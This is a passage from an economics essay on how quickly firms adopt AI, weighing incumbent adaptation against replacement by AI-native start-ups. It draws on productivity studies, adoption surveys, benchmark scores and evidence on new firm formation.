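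Firms built around AI can fix a bad design much more easily than the mills could. A cotton firm with the wrong building often had to close, but much of a badly designed claims process is software and written procedures. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot suggest that a firm could replace at least the software within weeks or months.

A milder version of the same sequence appears in modern American manufacturing. Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022) found that when more businesses entered an industry, productivity differences between businesses widened and productivity growth fell at first, especially in high-tech industries. A wave of AI start-ups could therefore make an industry's productivity figures look worse for a few years, in addition to any effect from the J-curve inside each firm.

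### Who produces growth now

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006), in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, found that virtually all labor productivity growth in American retail in the 1990s came from more productive new establishments displacing much less productive ones that closed.

However, an establishment is a single location, so this is weaker evidence for new *firms* than it seems. Walmart opened its first store in 1962, but when it opened another in the 1990s and a local shop closed, the data recorded an entry and an exit. An old insurer that founded a separate AI-based company and let its own claims department shrink could look much the same in such data.

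Entry matters less in manufacturing, at least in the United States. The same three economists found that plant openings and closings together accounted for about 25 percent of manufacturing productivity growth there between 1977 and 1992. A later study that used their method put the figure for China at 72 percent. Part of the difference arises because the Chinese study measured growth over a single nine-year period and the American one over five-year periods. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan showed in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* that entry and exit contribute more when researchers measure over a longer period, because bad plants have had longer to close and good ones longer to improve.

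But the share of productivity growth that comes from firm entry and exit also seems to depend on how fast the economy is growing. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to Chile and South Korea, which both had periods of fast and slow growth. When output per working-age person grew by less than 4 percent a year, entry and exit explained less than 25 percent of productivity growth in manufacturing on average. In faster periods they explained 37 to 58 percent.

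During the fast-growth periods in Chile and Korea, entering plants were more productive relative to their industries and closing plants were less productive, but their market shares did not change in any consistent way. New plants contributed more to growth because they were better, while taking customers no faster. Transformative AI would presumably bring fast growth too, so new firms might matter more than they do in ordinary American data, but this evidence is less promising for rapid replacement of old firms. It is also unclear whether new firms cause growth or growth attracts new firms. In the model that Asturias and colleagues built, making it cheaper to start a firm raises productivity, but making it easier to adopt good technology also raises productivity and then attracts more firms. The two reforms produce almost the same figures for growth and for the contribution of entry.

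Incumbents have a larger role in estimates that track firms instead of locations and cover nearly the whole private economy. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2016) estimates that established American firms produced 68 percent of productivity growth from 1983 to 1993 and 79 percent from 2003 to 2013. Firms' improvements to their own products accounted for 59 percent of all productivity growth in the earlier decade and 73 percent in the later one.

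Nobody can observe the innovations of every American firm, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues inferred them from changes in employment. In their model, a firm grows a little when it improves its own product, but when it takes over a rival's product, it grows a lot and the rival shrinks a lot. Real firms make more small changes in employment than they would if growth came mainly from taking over rivals' products.

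The size of the result depends on using employment. When the estimate is based on changes in manufacturers' productivity instead, firms' improvements to their own products fall to 41 percent of growth, and taking over rivals' products rises to 49 percent. In *Innovative Growth Accounting*, Klenow and Li (2020) used almost the same years but tracked which plants each firm opened and closed. They found that firms up to five years old produced almost half of all growth, three times their share of employment, while large established firms had a quarter of the jobs and produced a tenth of the growth. They still concluded that most growth came from firms improving their own products. The two studies' findings may differ less than they appear to, because a three-year-old firm that improves its product can count as both young and an incumbent.

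If incumbents usually produce most growth by improving what they already do, structural inertia can't slow ordinary improvements much. The theory allows for this, but it makes these figures a poor guide to technologies that require changes to the core, and the cotton mills may be a better one.

These percentages also don't measure how fast new firms replace old ones. Suppose new firms take over 10 percent of an industry's workers from firms that were half as productive. The industry's productivity rises by 10 percent, and the new firms may account for all of that growth, even though nine tenths of the workforce still works as before.

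### Fewer new firms than there used to be

Employment shares give a better idea of speed. Garcia-Macia and colleagues report that in the decade to 2013, firms less than five years old had about 15 percent of American private-sector jobs, excluding farming and a few other sectors. Suppose that every new firm used AI for most of its work, that no existing firm changed, and that new firms took 15 percent of the jobs still at existing firms every five years. AI-based firms would then have half of all jobs after about 21 years. In manufacturing, where young firms had only 5.6 percent of the jobs, the same calculation gives 60 years.

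These times would have been shorter in the decade to 1993, when young firms' share of jobs was 8 percentage points higher. That higher share brings the 21 years down to about 13. The five-year job creation rate also fell by 12 percentage points between the two decades, and Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute about two thirds of this fall to the decline in entrants.

Economists call this long decline a loss of business dynamism. The Congressional Research Service's *Is U.S. Entrepreneurship Declining?* (2024) gives the figures for establishments:

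| | 1978 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| New establishments, as a percentage of all establishments | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| Jobs at new establishments, as a percentage of all jobs | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| New firms with employees | 486,647 | 519,559 |

The number of new firms rose only 7 percent over 44 years, while the economy grew enormously. The percentage of establishments that closed each year stayed fairly level. Possible causes of the decline in the entry rate include difficulty raising capital and slower growth in the working-age population. Cheap AI labor might help with either. For example, a founder who needs ten employees instead of fifty can raise less money.

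New firm formation has recovered somewhat since the pandemic. Newman and Fikri of the Economic Innovation Group report that new firms made up 8.9 percent of all firms in 2021, the highest share since the Great Recession. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to start a business in 2019 and 5.5 million in 2023. In *Application Accepted*, O'Trakoun (2026) found that the boom in applications was continuing in April 2026.

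Business applications are a poor measure of the competition incumbents face because most never lead to a firm with employees. The U.S. Census Bureau (2026) expects applications filed in September 2026 to produce 29,022 businesses with employees within a year, or about one for every sixteen applications if people were still applying at the 2023 rate. Axios reports that an unusually large share of the businesses started in 2022 closed within three years, after interest rates and prices rose. The count of new establishments is also in some doubt. *New US Business Establishments Surging or Stalling* (2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes discrepancies in the data large enough to affect estimates of establishment size.

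The official series also can't yet settle whether AI has changed any of this, because it runs only to 2023 and most firms designed around AI agents are newer than that. Poleg's *New establishments as a share of active establishments* shows that the entry rate was still below its late-1970s level in 2023.

### Adaptation and selection together

The 21-year figure assumes that no old firm changes and that firms using AI grow no faster than other new firms. A simple model can relax both assumptions. Let S be the share of an industry's work done in the new way, such as the share of insurance claims that AI settles. Let a be the fraction of the remaining old-style work that incumbents convert each year, and let g be the entrants' growth advantage, meaning how much faster new-style work grows than old-style work. Then

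dS/dt = (a + gS)(1 − S)

The term 1 − S is the work still done in the old way. Incumbents convert a steady fraction of it. Entrants win a fraction gS, which is tiny while they are small and increases as they grow. The time for the share to rise from S₀ to S₁ is

t = [1/(a + g)] × ln{[(a + gS₁)(1 − S₀)] / [(a + gS₀)(1 − S₁)]}

Starting from 1 percent, this gives:

| Incumbents' conversion rate (a) | Entrants' growth advantage (g) | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 90% |
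|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 23 | 34 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 14 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

These rates are illustrative, but history gives some idea which are realistic. AT&T went from almost no automatic telephones in 1919 to 60 percent in 1940, converting about 4 percent of the remaining manual telephones a year. So a rate of 0.05 is slightly faster than a powerful company managed with a difficult technology. With a growth advantage of 0.2, entrants' share at first grows by about 22 percent a year, and the whole change takes a few decades, as it did when cars replaced horses in the United States. With an advantage of 1, their share nearly triples in the first year. Start-ups sometimes grow that fast, but such growth is much harder for a company that already has a fifth of its market.

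Adaptation and selection together can be fairly quick even if neither is fast alone. On their own, incumbents that convert 5 percent of their remaining work each year take 14 years to get halfway, and entrants with an advantage of 0.2 take 23 years, but together they take 7. If either process is very fast, the other hardly matters. Incumbents that converted a quarter of their remaining work each year would get halfway in under three years without any entrants.

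The delay is therefore long only if existing firms are slow to adapt and new firms are slow to take their customers. Evidence that big companies are sluggish is not enough on its own to infer a long deployment lag, and neither is evidence that start-ups are struggling.

The table also shows that the answer depends on what counts as a large share. Adaptation alone reaches 50 percent nine years sooner than selection with an advantage of 0.2, because selection starts slowly. But adaptation reaches 90 percent twelve years later, because selection finishes quickly while the most reluctant incumbents take a very long time to convert at a constant rate.

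### Where the model is too simple

The combined times are too short because the model gives converted incumbents the same growth advantage as entrants. In the model, an old insurer that adopts AI immediately starts winning customers as fast as a new one. If only entrants have the advantage, the 7 years become about 12, and the 2.8 years become about 4.

The model also omits firms founded after the start, which makes selection look too slow. It begins with 1 percent of the work in new firms and lets only those firms grow. Suppose ordinary turnover moves 3 percent of the remaining old-style work to new firms each year, which is about the American average. If all of those firms used AI and had a growth advantage of 0.2, the time to reach half of the work would fall from 23 years to about 9, even if no incumbent changed. If only one in ten used AI, the time would be about 18 years.

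A constant growth advantage is also unrealistic. The cotton mills suggest the advantage may be low at first, while new firms are still working out how to organize themselves. If entrants spent ten years on this without gaining any share, the 4.6-year case would take nearly 15 years. The advantage may also shrink later, when the remaining customers are those who care most about an established name, or when growth requires licenses and capital. The model accounts for the liability of newness only through a lower g. On the other hand, better and cheaper AI might raise both rates every year.

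The model's least realistic feature is probably its assumption that incumbents behave the same way whatever entrants do. An insurer's board may ignore a newcomer with 1 percent of the market but respond urgently once it has 10 percent. Suppose incumbents convert nothing until entrants with an advantage of 0.2 reach 10 percent, then convert a quarter of their remaining work each year. AI's share of the work takes 12 years to reach 10 percent and less than 2 more to reach 50. An observer in year ten would see AI doing 7 percent of the work and incumbents converting nothing, and would have good reason to predict, wrongly, that AI was still more than a decade from doing half of it.

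## What established firms have done with AI so far

How soon AI does half the work in an industry depends partly on how fast established firms shift their existing work to AI. Nobody measures that rate directly. Surveys from 2026 mostly count firms that use AI for anything at all, so an insurer whose marketing staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI to settle claims.

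### The Census figures

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the largest of these surveys, with a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. From November 2025 to February 2026, the survey included a supplement on AI, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10 percent. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18 percent of firms had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32 percent.

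Most of this use was narrow. The supplement listed 15 business functions, and 57 percent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, with 52 percent of these firms using AI for it, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. Workers most often used AI for writing or editing. Two thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks, and most firms that had replaced any tasks had replaced only a few.

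Few businesses said AI had changed their total employment. Over six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced employment and 2.3 percent said it had increased it, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). Both shares were about the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

The share of firms using AI has since risen. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Census results, gives 24.6 percent for the survey period ending October 4, 2026, and 25.0 percent for the one ending November 1. The Census Bureau changed its question between those dates to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, to comply with an executive order. Willison wondered whether the change would affect the answers (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The figure fell by 0.4 percentage points in the first survey with the new wording,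 which is within its usual variation.

In early October, 27.6 percent of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly above the national figure. A clinic that uses AI only to write letters counts as a user, so this figure is compatible with the forecast that AI will spread slowly where errors are dangerous.

### Executives and usage logs

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia over the same winter. They found much wider use, at 69 percent of firms, but hardly any effect. More than 90 percent of executives said AI had not changed employment at their own firm over the past three years, and 89 percent said it had not changed productivity, measured as sales per employee. The first version of the paper reported that over 80 percent saw no impact on either,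 a lower figure that may count only executives who saw neither effect.

The executives expected AI to have small effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent in total over that period. They used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

Surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organizations buy and manage centrally. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. The amount of text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold among organizations that already had the product in June 2025, so counting adopters would have missed about half the growth.

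Use also accelerated in early 2026 among both recent and long-standing customers. If firms mainly needed time to learn, use should have accelerated at different times for the two groups. The simultaneous rise suggests that something changed for every customer at once, perhaps a better model or a new feature. Some of the rise may only reflect models writing longer answers.

The most widespread use was documentation and technical writing, which more than half of active users did in a given week. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, and executives sent fewer than average. Message counts are a crude measure of importance, but the people with the authority to redesign a department seem to be among the lighter users.

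### Why the surveys disagree

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. With the Census Bureau's older question and its employment-weighted figure added, the results look like this:

| Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, old Census question | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
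| Businesses, new Census question | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| Businesses, new Census question | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers | People using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Executives | Firms using AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

Several of these could be right at once. An economy might have 99 firms of ten people and one firm of 1,000. If 15 of the small firms and the large one use AI, then 16 percent of firms use it, but 58 percent of workers are at a firm that does. If half the staff at the small adopters and 60 percent at the large one use it personally, 34 percent of all workers do.

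Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of all firms but have 56 percent of the jobs. Allen therefore thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they count different things and sample different firms. This is doubtful, because weighting the Census result by employment raises it from 18 to 32 percent, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the unweighted result and the executives' 78 percent.

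Wording probably explains a good part of the rest. When the Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, the reported rate nearly doubled, and in manufacturing it rose by 159 percent. Within the supplement, 23 percent of firms said their workers used AI for work tasks, while 18 percent said the business used it. An owner may not count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the company.

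Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Senior executives should know more, but Allen suggests they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index from the payments company Ramp that counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. More than half of Ramp's customers did so in September 2026. But the index misses free tools and AI built into other software, and Ramp's customers may not be typical businesses. The highest estimate comes from a 2026 McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organization. However, Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36 percent of them worked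 at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

None of these figures measures the share of work that AI does. Frequency of use is a slightly closer measure. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week.

### Large firms adopt more

In nearly every source, large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In Willison's tabulation of the Census data, averaged over six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 22.1 percent of firms with 10 to 19 and 23.3 percent of the smallest firms. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a study of 15 countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that industry does not account for the difference between large and small firms. Among American public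 companies, the median buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees and the median non-buyer had 424.

Higher AI use among large firms doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that size brings inertia, because a large firm has many more chances to adopt AI somewhere. If a firm of 250 people were made up of 25 ten-person firms, each with an independent 22 percent chance of using AI, 99.8 percent of such large firms would use it somewhere. Departments share budgets and security rules, so their decisions aren't independent, but the 40.7 percent rate among large firms still doesn't prove that they find change easy.

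Depth of use is a better test, and the best evidence suggests that large firms do worse on it. Among the public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, those with more employees used it less per employee. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly wage records to follow Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 percent further behind its earlier trend than employment at non-adopters had. The gap came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people, especially for jobs that AI can help with, but did not lay people off.

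So small Danish firms may have changed how they staff their work, while large ones added a tool. But the firms chose whether to adopt AI, and some might have slowed their hiring without it. The result could also explain why executives report so little effect on jobs, since a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of it as AI reducing employment.

Large firms may, however, have started to use AI more extensively since the Danish data ended. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. "Scaling" can mean many things, though, and I trust payroll records more than this survey.

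Structural inertia theory is about changes to a firm's core, so large firms' readiness to add a tool doesn't contradict it. These data give the theory little support, though. AI is rarest in production, where it would be most likely to change the core, but firms would also keep it out of production if it couldn't do the work. The theory fits least well with Yotzov and colleagues' finding that older firms use AI less, because it expects age to slow changes to the core more than the addition of a tool.

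### A sixteenfold improvement

If Patel is right that firms have been slow to adopt AI because the models lack abilities, adoption should speed up as the models improve. The models have improved greatly on one test of paid work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers, including animations, architectural designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the brief and the files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent of October 2025 succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese press report, says the best score rose to 4.17 percent and then to 16.1 percent in July 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude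 Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Date of the score | Best score | Census period ending | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | November 16, 2025 | 17.3% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | July 12, 2026 | 21.5% |
| November 9, 2026 | 41.3% | November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |

The best score became more than 16 times as high, while the share of firms using AI became about 1.4 times as high. This comparison doesn't show that something other than capability held firms back.

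The dates are the most obvious problem. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 eight days after the last Census period ended, so no firm in the table could have used it. Two leading models already available to firms in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent. Most of the improvement up to that level had also come in the previous few months, which is too little time for even an eager firm to reorganize.

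The two columns also measure different things. A firm that already uses AI for marketing answers yes when the Census Bureau asks whether it uses AI, and it would still answer yes if AI took over its design work. The Census figure could therefore stay the same even if those firms came to use AI much more.

A large improvement in AI may also have no effect on a firm's decisions until it passes a threshold. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an AI attempt costs $50 and checking the result costs $40. If the firm tries AI first and hires the freelancer whenever AI fails, its average cost per project is $285 when AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, $248 at 21 percent and $207 at 41.3 percent. Hiring the freelancer from the start is cheaper in all three cases. AI saves money only above 45 percent, so the firm could sensibly ignore a sixteenfold improvement in the success rate and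 then start using AI after a small further one. If the attempt and the check cost $60 together, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

These costs are invented, but most models in the July test had a spending limit of $50 per project. Fable 5 had a limit of $150 and worked with a second agent, which checked each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. A firm that bought only the model would not have had the second agent.

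Finally, the test doesn't measure whether an agent can learn how a particular office works, which is the ability Patel considers most important. Each brief includes all the information needed for the project, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required dealing with other people.

Some evidence suggests that better models sped up adoption. In four-survey averages of the Census data, the share of firms using AI rose by 2.4 percentage points in the 20 weeks to late April 2026 and by 3.9 points in the next 20. The first increase was about what firms had expected. According to TechInformed, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis found that over 20 percent of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent did. The second increase was larger than firms had expected. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*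 (2026) covers surveys to early May, in which at most 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI six months later. By early October, 24.6 percent were using it.

That is a small surprise, and technologies often spread faster at this stage anyway. The comparison does show that AI's performance on freelance projects can rise sharply without an equally quick rise in the number of firms using AI.

### What keeps use shallow

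AI models still lack some of the capabilities firms need. Epoch AI, a research organization, tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Unlike the freelance projects, these tasks require the model to find much of the context for itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best models of October 2026 earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a November test, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A firm that tried to hand over whole jobs like these would have been disappointed, even if its organization were flexible enough to do so.

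AI's capability can't explain why people with nearly the same job differ so much in whether they use it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American workers about their occupations and tasks and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Measures of which tasks AI could help with explain only some of the variation in use. Workers who don't use it may lack training or permission, or may not want to, and only some of those reasons are organizational inertia.

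Earlier investment in staff, procedures and systems seems to help firms adopt AI. Chatterji and colleagues used public companies' accumulated spending on sales, general and administrative costs as a rough measure of investment in procedures, training and management. Companies with more of this accumulated spending per employee in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise later. The association was half as strong, and no longer statistically significant, when they excluded technology companies and other research-intensive industries. The OECD study also found more adoption among firms with better-educated staff, stronger computing skills and more digital systems already in place.

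The Census supplement gives the most direct evidence on deeper adoption. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report AI-related job cuts if they used AI in more business functions and had made operational investments, such as training and changes to workflows. Once the analysis included those two factors, workers' use of AI for their tasks had no significant link to job cuts. This fits the idea that AI use has larger effects when firms make complementary changes, though a firm that already planned to cut staff might reorganize for that reason.

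Costa (2026) goes further in *The Deployment Wall*, arguing that it is a mistake to blame the models at all. Costa attributes stalled projects to scattered data, access rights, security, governance, cost and the work of changing people's habits. The list is plausible, but Costa works for a company that sells technology services, the paper's figures for how many projects fail at each stage are illustrative, and Epoch's results contradict its main premise.

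Firms seem to have adopted AI most extensively in software development. About two in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organizations were scaling coding agents, and 32 percent said theirs had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves.

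## Whether firms built around AI can get past the incumbents

Firms built around AI have no existing organization to restructure, but they shorten the delay in deployment only if they take a large amount of work from incumbents. Their supporters often cite how few people these firms employ or how many founders are starting them, but neither shows that incumbents are losing customers.

There is fairly good evidence that AI-native start-ups employ fewer people than other start-ups, and reasonable evidence that AI leads people to start more firms. Evidence that these firms are winning customers from incumbents comes almost entirely from the software industry.

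### Smaller teams

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares AI-native start-ups with others of the same industry and age. The sample includes companies that went through the incubator Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, and American companies that first raised venture capital in those years. The AI-native start-ups had 25 percent fewer staff and about half a level less hierarchy. Engineers made up a 13 percent larger share of their workforce, while the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15 percent smaller. Investors valued them about as highly as their larger peers.

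The 25 percent figure comes from the nearly 2,900 Y Combinator companies. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports a 12 percent difference in the much larger sample of venture-backed companies. Before adjustment, the average AI start-up from Y Combinator had about 13 workers and the average non-AI one had 42. Most of that gap therefore reflects AI start-ups' industries and how recently they were founded.

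Kim and Koning distinguish two ways in which AI could make a firm smaller. In the process channel, staff use AI tools to do their jobs, as when an engineer writes code with an AI editor. In the product channel, AI does the work inside the product the firm sells. FazeShift, for example, handles invoicing and collections for other companies with a team of ten, where a much larger staff would normally be needed.

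Only building AI into products seems to matter for headcount. Kim and Koning found that firms that did this had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. Job advertisements at AI-native firms named tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot about 2.6 times as often as other firms' advertisements, but naming them did not predict a smaller staff after controlling for other differences. A new insurer whose AI settles claims would count as building AI into its product, because settling claims is what it sells. If its staff only used AI to draft letters, these results give little reason to expect it to be leaner than a comparable old insurer.

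Job advertisements are a crude measure of how a firm works, though. These start-ups were all founded in 2024 or earlier, so most took shape before AI agents could do much unsupervised. The comparison is also only a correlation, since founders who prefer small teams may be drawn to AI.

The valuations are weaker evidence of efficiency than they look. In the larger sample, AI start-ups were worth 76 percent more per employee. If they had the same total value as other start-ups and 12 percent fewer staff, the difference per employee would be about 14 percent. The rest has to come from investors paying more for AI companies, and investors in those years may have been too optimistic about AI. Headcount is also somewhat misleading when a firm buys so much of its work from other companies, because it leaves out the people at those companies who do the work.

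### Growth with fewer employees

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American start-ups until August 2025, all founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. They used the jobs at each start-up in autumn 2022 to estimate what share of its staff's tasks generative AI could do. They then compared more exposed start-ups, where that share was higher, with less exposed ones in the same industry and state.

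Employment fell by 7.5 percent at start-ups where AI could do every task, relative to those where it could do none. Hardly any start-up is that exposed, and for the median one Gupta and colleagues calculate a fall of 3.1 percent. However, they give the median exposure as 40.5 percent in one place and 31 percent in another, and the lower figure implies a fall of 2.4 percent. Where a founder had a computer science degree, the fall at full exposure was much larger, at about 19 percent.

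Young companies used to show investors that they were succeeding by hiring. But the start-ups more exposed to AI became 21 percent more likely than before to receive venture capital, even as they shrank, and more likely to be in the top quarter for sales. Their contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub rose by 64 percent, but that increase is hard to interpret because an AI tool can multiply changes to code without giving customers anything more, and Gupta and colleagues could match only a fifth of the start-ups to GitHub accounts.

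The timing is a little suspicious, because employment began to fall in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release, which gave companies very little time to learn a new tool and dismiss people because of it. Venture capital was also becoming scarcer, which could also have contributed to the fall. But Gupta and colleagues found similar results when they excluded technology industries, and again when they excluded all start-ups that had already raised venture capital, so scarce funding is probably not the whole explanation.

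### Teaching start-ups to reorganize

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) gives better evidence about cause because it reports a randomized experiment, run with 515 high-growth start-ups in a ten-week program. All of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how AI-native companies had reorganized their work, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

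The start-ups that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI than the control group did, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They sought 39.5 percent less outside capital and did not seek more labor than the control group.

The largest revenue gains were in the top tenth of start-ups, so the typical one may have gained little. The dollar amounts were probably small too. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one success, a start-up that built an AI system for classification, compliance checks and bid pricing, and went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers. At about $10,000 a customer, four more would double its revenue.

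Even so, the experiment complicates the usual view that start-ups adapt quickly and incumbents slowly. These companies had the models, the training and no old departments to defend, and they still missed profitable uses of AI until somebody showed them examples. Not knowing where AI helps is a separate obstacle from inertia, and old firms presumably face it too, but it is easy to remove. A case study that helps a start-up can also help an incumbent, although the incumbent will find it harder to act on.

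### Companies that agents run

The AI-native firms in these studies still employ people to do much of the work. Information about agent-native firms, where AI agents do most of the work, comes mainly from press reports. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes founders whose agents answer sales emails and monitor the finances.

*AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026), a Chinese article on Sina Finance, describes a company that Ben Broca founded in California in December 2025 to sell AI tools to entrepreneurs. By August 2026 it had 10,000 paying customers and was on course for $10 million in revenue that year, and he had never hired anybody. AI writes and debugs the code, replies to emails, signs up users and issues refunds when something goes wrong. The article also reports that the number of one-person businesses on the payments platform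 Stripe with over $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with over $10 million nearly tripled. It doesn't give the starting numbers, which could be tiny.

Broca's business suits AI agents unusually well. A mistaken refund costs little, and his customers are entrepreneurs who have chosen to use AI. It is also not clear that he is taking work from an incumbent.

Larger AI-native companies still seem to need more people as they grow. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* that Lovable, which sells a tool for building software with AI, went from $100 million in annual recurring revenue in July 2025 to more than $400 million in March 2026. Its staff also grew from 45 to 146, so revenue per employee rose by only about a quarter, from $2.2 million to $2.7 million.

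Agents also have trouble working together. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and firm size, cites estimates that output grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. In its model, better coordination eventually makes firms smaller, because each firm can sell only so much and needs fewer agents to produce it. If that's right, a large incumbent would lose its business to many small firms rather than to one large agent-run firm.

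### More new firms

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, split American industries at the median by how much people in their occupations used Anthropic's Claude. After generative AI arrived, the number of newly founded firms grew over 20 percent more in the more exposed industries than in the rest. Monthly business applications, which Bena and colleagues could compare only across about 20 broad sectors, grew 3.8 percent more. The new firms were smaller, but their total employment still rose 7 percent in the more exposed industries relative to the others. The Claude data come from December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so a wave of AI start-ups could itself have raised an industry's measured exposure. This is less worrying because industries rank in broadly the same order on two other exposure measures.

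Data from China support the same conclusion. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, mapped more than 12 million company registrations from 2021 to 2024 onto cells of about five square kilometers. They compared cells where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, the cells with patents gained about five more firms per quarter than the others, or about 51,000 across the country, which was 6 percent of all new firms. All of the increase came from firms with little registered capital, while registrations of larger firms fell.

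*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) used the same American applications data as Bena and colleagues, but with an older exposure index and another year of data. Applications grew faster in sectors more exposed to AI between October 2022 and March 2026. The relationship appeared in early 2023, faded for about a year, and then grew steadily from spring 2024. That pattern fits the improvement in AI models better than a single shock from ChatGPT. However, the result is a correlation across only 19 sectors, and across 83 narrower industries it appeared only when larger industries were given more weight.

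All of these studies compare places or industries, so they can't show how many extra firms AI created overall. Suppose two industries would each have had 100 new firms, but ten founders switch from the less exposed industry to the more exposed one. The more exposed industry then has 110 new firms and the other has 90. A comparison would find 22 percent more entry in the more exposed industry, although the total hasn't changed. Similarly, founders in the Chinese study could have registered a company near the AI engineers instead of a few streets away.

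The national totals suggest some switching. *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow* (Beliūnas, 2026) reports a record 5.67 million American business applications for 2025, only about 3 percent more than in 2023. Gallacher also found that applications from businesses planning to pay wages had fallen since 2022, while total applications had risen. AI seems to be producing many one-person businesses.

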